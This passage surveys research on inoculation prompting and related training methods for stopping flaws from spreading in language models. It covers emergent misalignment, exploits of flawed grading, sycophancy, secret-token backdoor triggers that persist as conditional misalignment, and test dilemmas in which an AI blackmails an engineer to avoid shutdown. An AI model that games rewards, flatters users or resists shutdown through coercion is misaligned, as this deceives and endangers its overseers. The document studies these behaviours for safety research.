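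Another experiment used a mixture of Spanish and French responses for training. Adding an instruction to speak Spanish to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably spoke French. Inoculation can therefore resolve a disagreement between demonstrators if someone knows which examples belong to which group.

Their more practical test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated this effect for three datasets: insecure code, solutions that exploit flawed grading, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code, which the instruction hadn't mentioned.

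Wichers and colleagues tested smaller models on four tasks:

| Wanted behavior | Flaw in the examples | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python functions | The code works only for the test case shown | More correct solutions and fewer that pass only the test shown |
| Rate restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always rate higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
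| Find greatest common divisors | The model always agrees with the user | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse math |
| Reply persuasively to online posts | The replies are toxic | Less harassment with four of five prompts |

In the coding test, every training example was flawed, yet models trained with two of the four prompts solved more problems than before training. They probably learned Python syntax and how to follow the request without learning to cheat. Training normally and adding a warning only at test time worked less well in all four tasks.

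Bhalla and colleagues planted five unwanted traits, including overconfidence and excessive formality, in about 5% of a model's training data. Inoculation substantially reduced all five, as did two other methods based on the same principle. One subtracted a score for the trait from the reward, and the other pushed the network's internal activity toward the trait during training. Deleting the words that expressed the trait was less reliable for diffuse traits.

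In reinforcement learning, the inoculation prompt can also steer the model toward bad strategies while it explores. Still, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production training.

### The instruction has to describe the flaw

The effect depends on the content of the training prompt. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared a prompt about subtle errors with a similarly worded one that mentioned code but no errors, and only the first worked. They also trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret token appeared. A prompt describing the model as malicious when it sees "an unusual token" largely removed this behavior, even though it didn't identify the token. A prompt that mentioned malice but no token was much less effective.

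Small differences in wording can matter a lot. In the math task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise people less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* adds that the model must give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with wrong ones. On that paper's rebuilt version of the math test, inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction.

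Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the flaw before training. In four cases, the correlation between this measure and the prompt's success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, no prompt made the model cheat at coding before training, but inoculation still worked. The log-ratio account does not easily explain this result, although a prompt could raise the probability of cheating a thousandfold and still leave it too rare to show up in a test.

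Whether an instruction works as a description of a trait depends on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect. An instruction's meaning also does not fully explain whether it works. When training data secretly transmitted a liking for owls, a prompt about hating owls prevented the transfer, but one about loving birds did not.

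### When the flaw comes back

Inoculation can leave a trait in the model and tie it to the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models looked aligned on standard questions but misbehaved under prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, including some that were harmless and some that had the opposite meaning. It is as if telling the cup robot to keep the cup away from the laptop triggered a crossing.

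Diluting flawed data with good data also leaves hidden misalignment. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3%. With inoculation, the hidden misalignment was weaker but still present when the model had generated the training responses itself or when the examples included reasoning.

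Wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next helped wanted traits carry over but also brought back some unwanted traits. This makes earlier results harder to interpret, since a trait may be weaker at test time simply because the prompt has changed.

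O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used an invented token to try to separate a model's behavior with and without the inoculation prompt more cleanly. Before fine-tuning, they trained a model on documents describing the token as a marker for situations where AIs may misbehave. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt for a dataset of dangerous advice. The rate of dangerous advice without the token fell from 49% to 21%, but an ordinary inoculation prompt did better. Prompts resembling the training prompts still brought back some misbehavior, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

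### Keeping some examples under ordinary instructions

If every example has the inoculation prompt, the model never sees the wanted behavior under an ordinary instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation prompting:

1. Find a small set of examples that clearly lack the flaw.
2. Pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the flaw, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and instructions to avoid it.
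3. Repeat them more often in training.
4. Add the inoculation prompt to all the other examples.

In the main tests, 5% of the examples were clean, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25%. If 50 clean examples filled 250 of 1,000 training slots, for instance, the model would see each one five times. In the cup example, safe deliveries would appear often under ordinary instructions, and crossings would appear only under instructions to cross.

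Across six combinations of models and traits, models trained with the stratified method showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than those trained with ordinary inoculation, and kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples explains part of this improvement, but the stratified method still did better when ordinary inoculation used the same examples equally often. Training only on the small clean set taught much less of the wanted trait, and training on it for longer often lowered response quality.

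Treating a flawed example as clean substantially increased the unwanted trait, because the model was then trained on the flaw under an ordinary instruction. Giving a clean example the inoculation prompt did little harm, so it is safer to treat an example as flawed when in doubt.

The model can still show the flaw when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this by replacing some of the flawed responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The flaw fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, so replacing half of the responses about halved it.

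### Putting the flaw in a removable adapter

A prompt can't account for a flaw if the model refuses to produce it, can't produce it, or doesn't follow instructions well. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network. They train one adapter on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait, then freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one to do the task, using the flawed examples. Because the first adapter already produces the flaw, training pushes the second less toward producing it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

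One test used French responses encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't reproduce on request. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training contained no unencoded French. The adapters also worked for hate speech that a model refused to write, and they left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than prompts did.

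The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting. Two versions that learn when to weaken the first adapter kept more of the wanted traits, but suppressed the unwanted ones less and left more triggers. The averages over nine setups were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are.

These experiments all used language models. A robot policy that mostly ignores object names, like those in the previous section, would probably gain little from an instruction that mentions the laptop. An adapter trained on crossings might work better, since it doesn't depend on the policy following instructions.

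### Good examples with stated reasons

Inoculation tries to stop a flaw from spreading beyond its examples. The opposite task is to make good behavior spread. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it then took the unethical option:

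| Training data | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. All the examples in the second row avoided the unethical option, so correct actions alone taught the model surprisingly little. To get the reasoning in the next two rows, the researchers added an instruction about ethics when generating the responses, then removed it before training. Inoculation does the reverse. The responses are written without the instruction, which is then added for training.

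Removing the instruction might help because a careful ethical response is less expected without it, so the log ratio is higher and the model has more to learn. When the researchers put a prompt encouraging ruthlessness before good responses, misbehavior fell further. Suppose a good response has a target probability of 0.9. If its probability is 0.2 under a neutral prompt and 0.02 under the ruthless one, the log ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.8.

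The datasets of similar dilemmas mostly improved results on the matching test and did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. In the advice dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This dataset differed more from the test but did better in the audits. Its quality mattered a great deal. The rate of unethical actions was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

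In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and the stories may have helped simply by showing kind and ethical AIs.

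They also don't expect good examples and reasons to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Inoculation is meant for that situation, so a developer may want both. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers some early support for combining them. It found that inoculation worked without measurable interference on two small models whose earlier training data had been selected to encourage good behavior.
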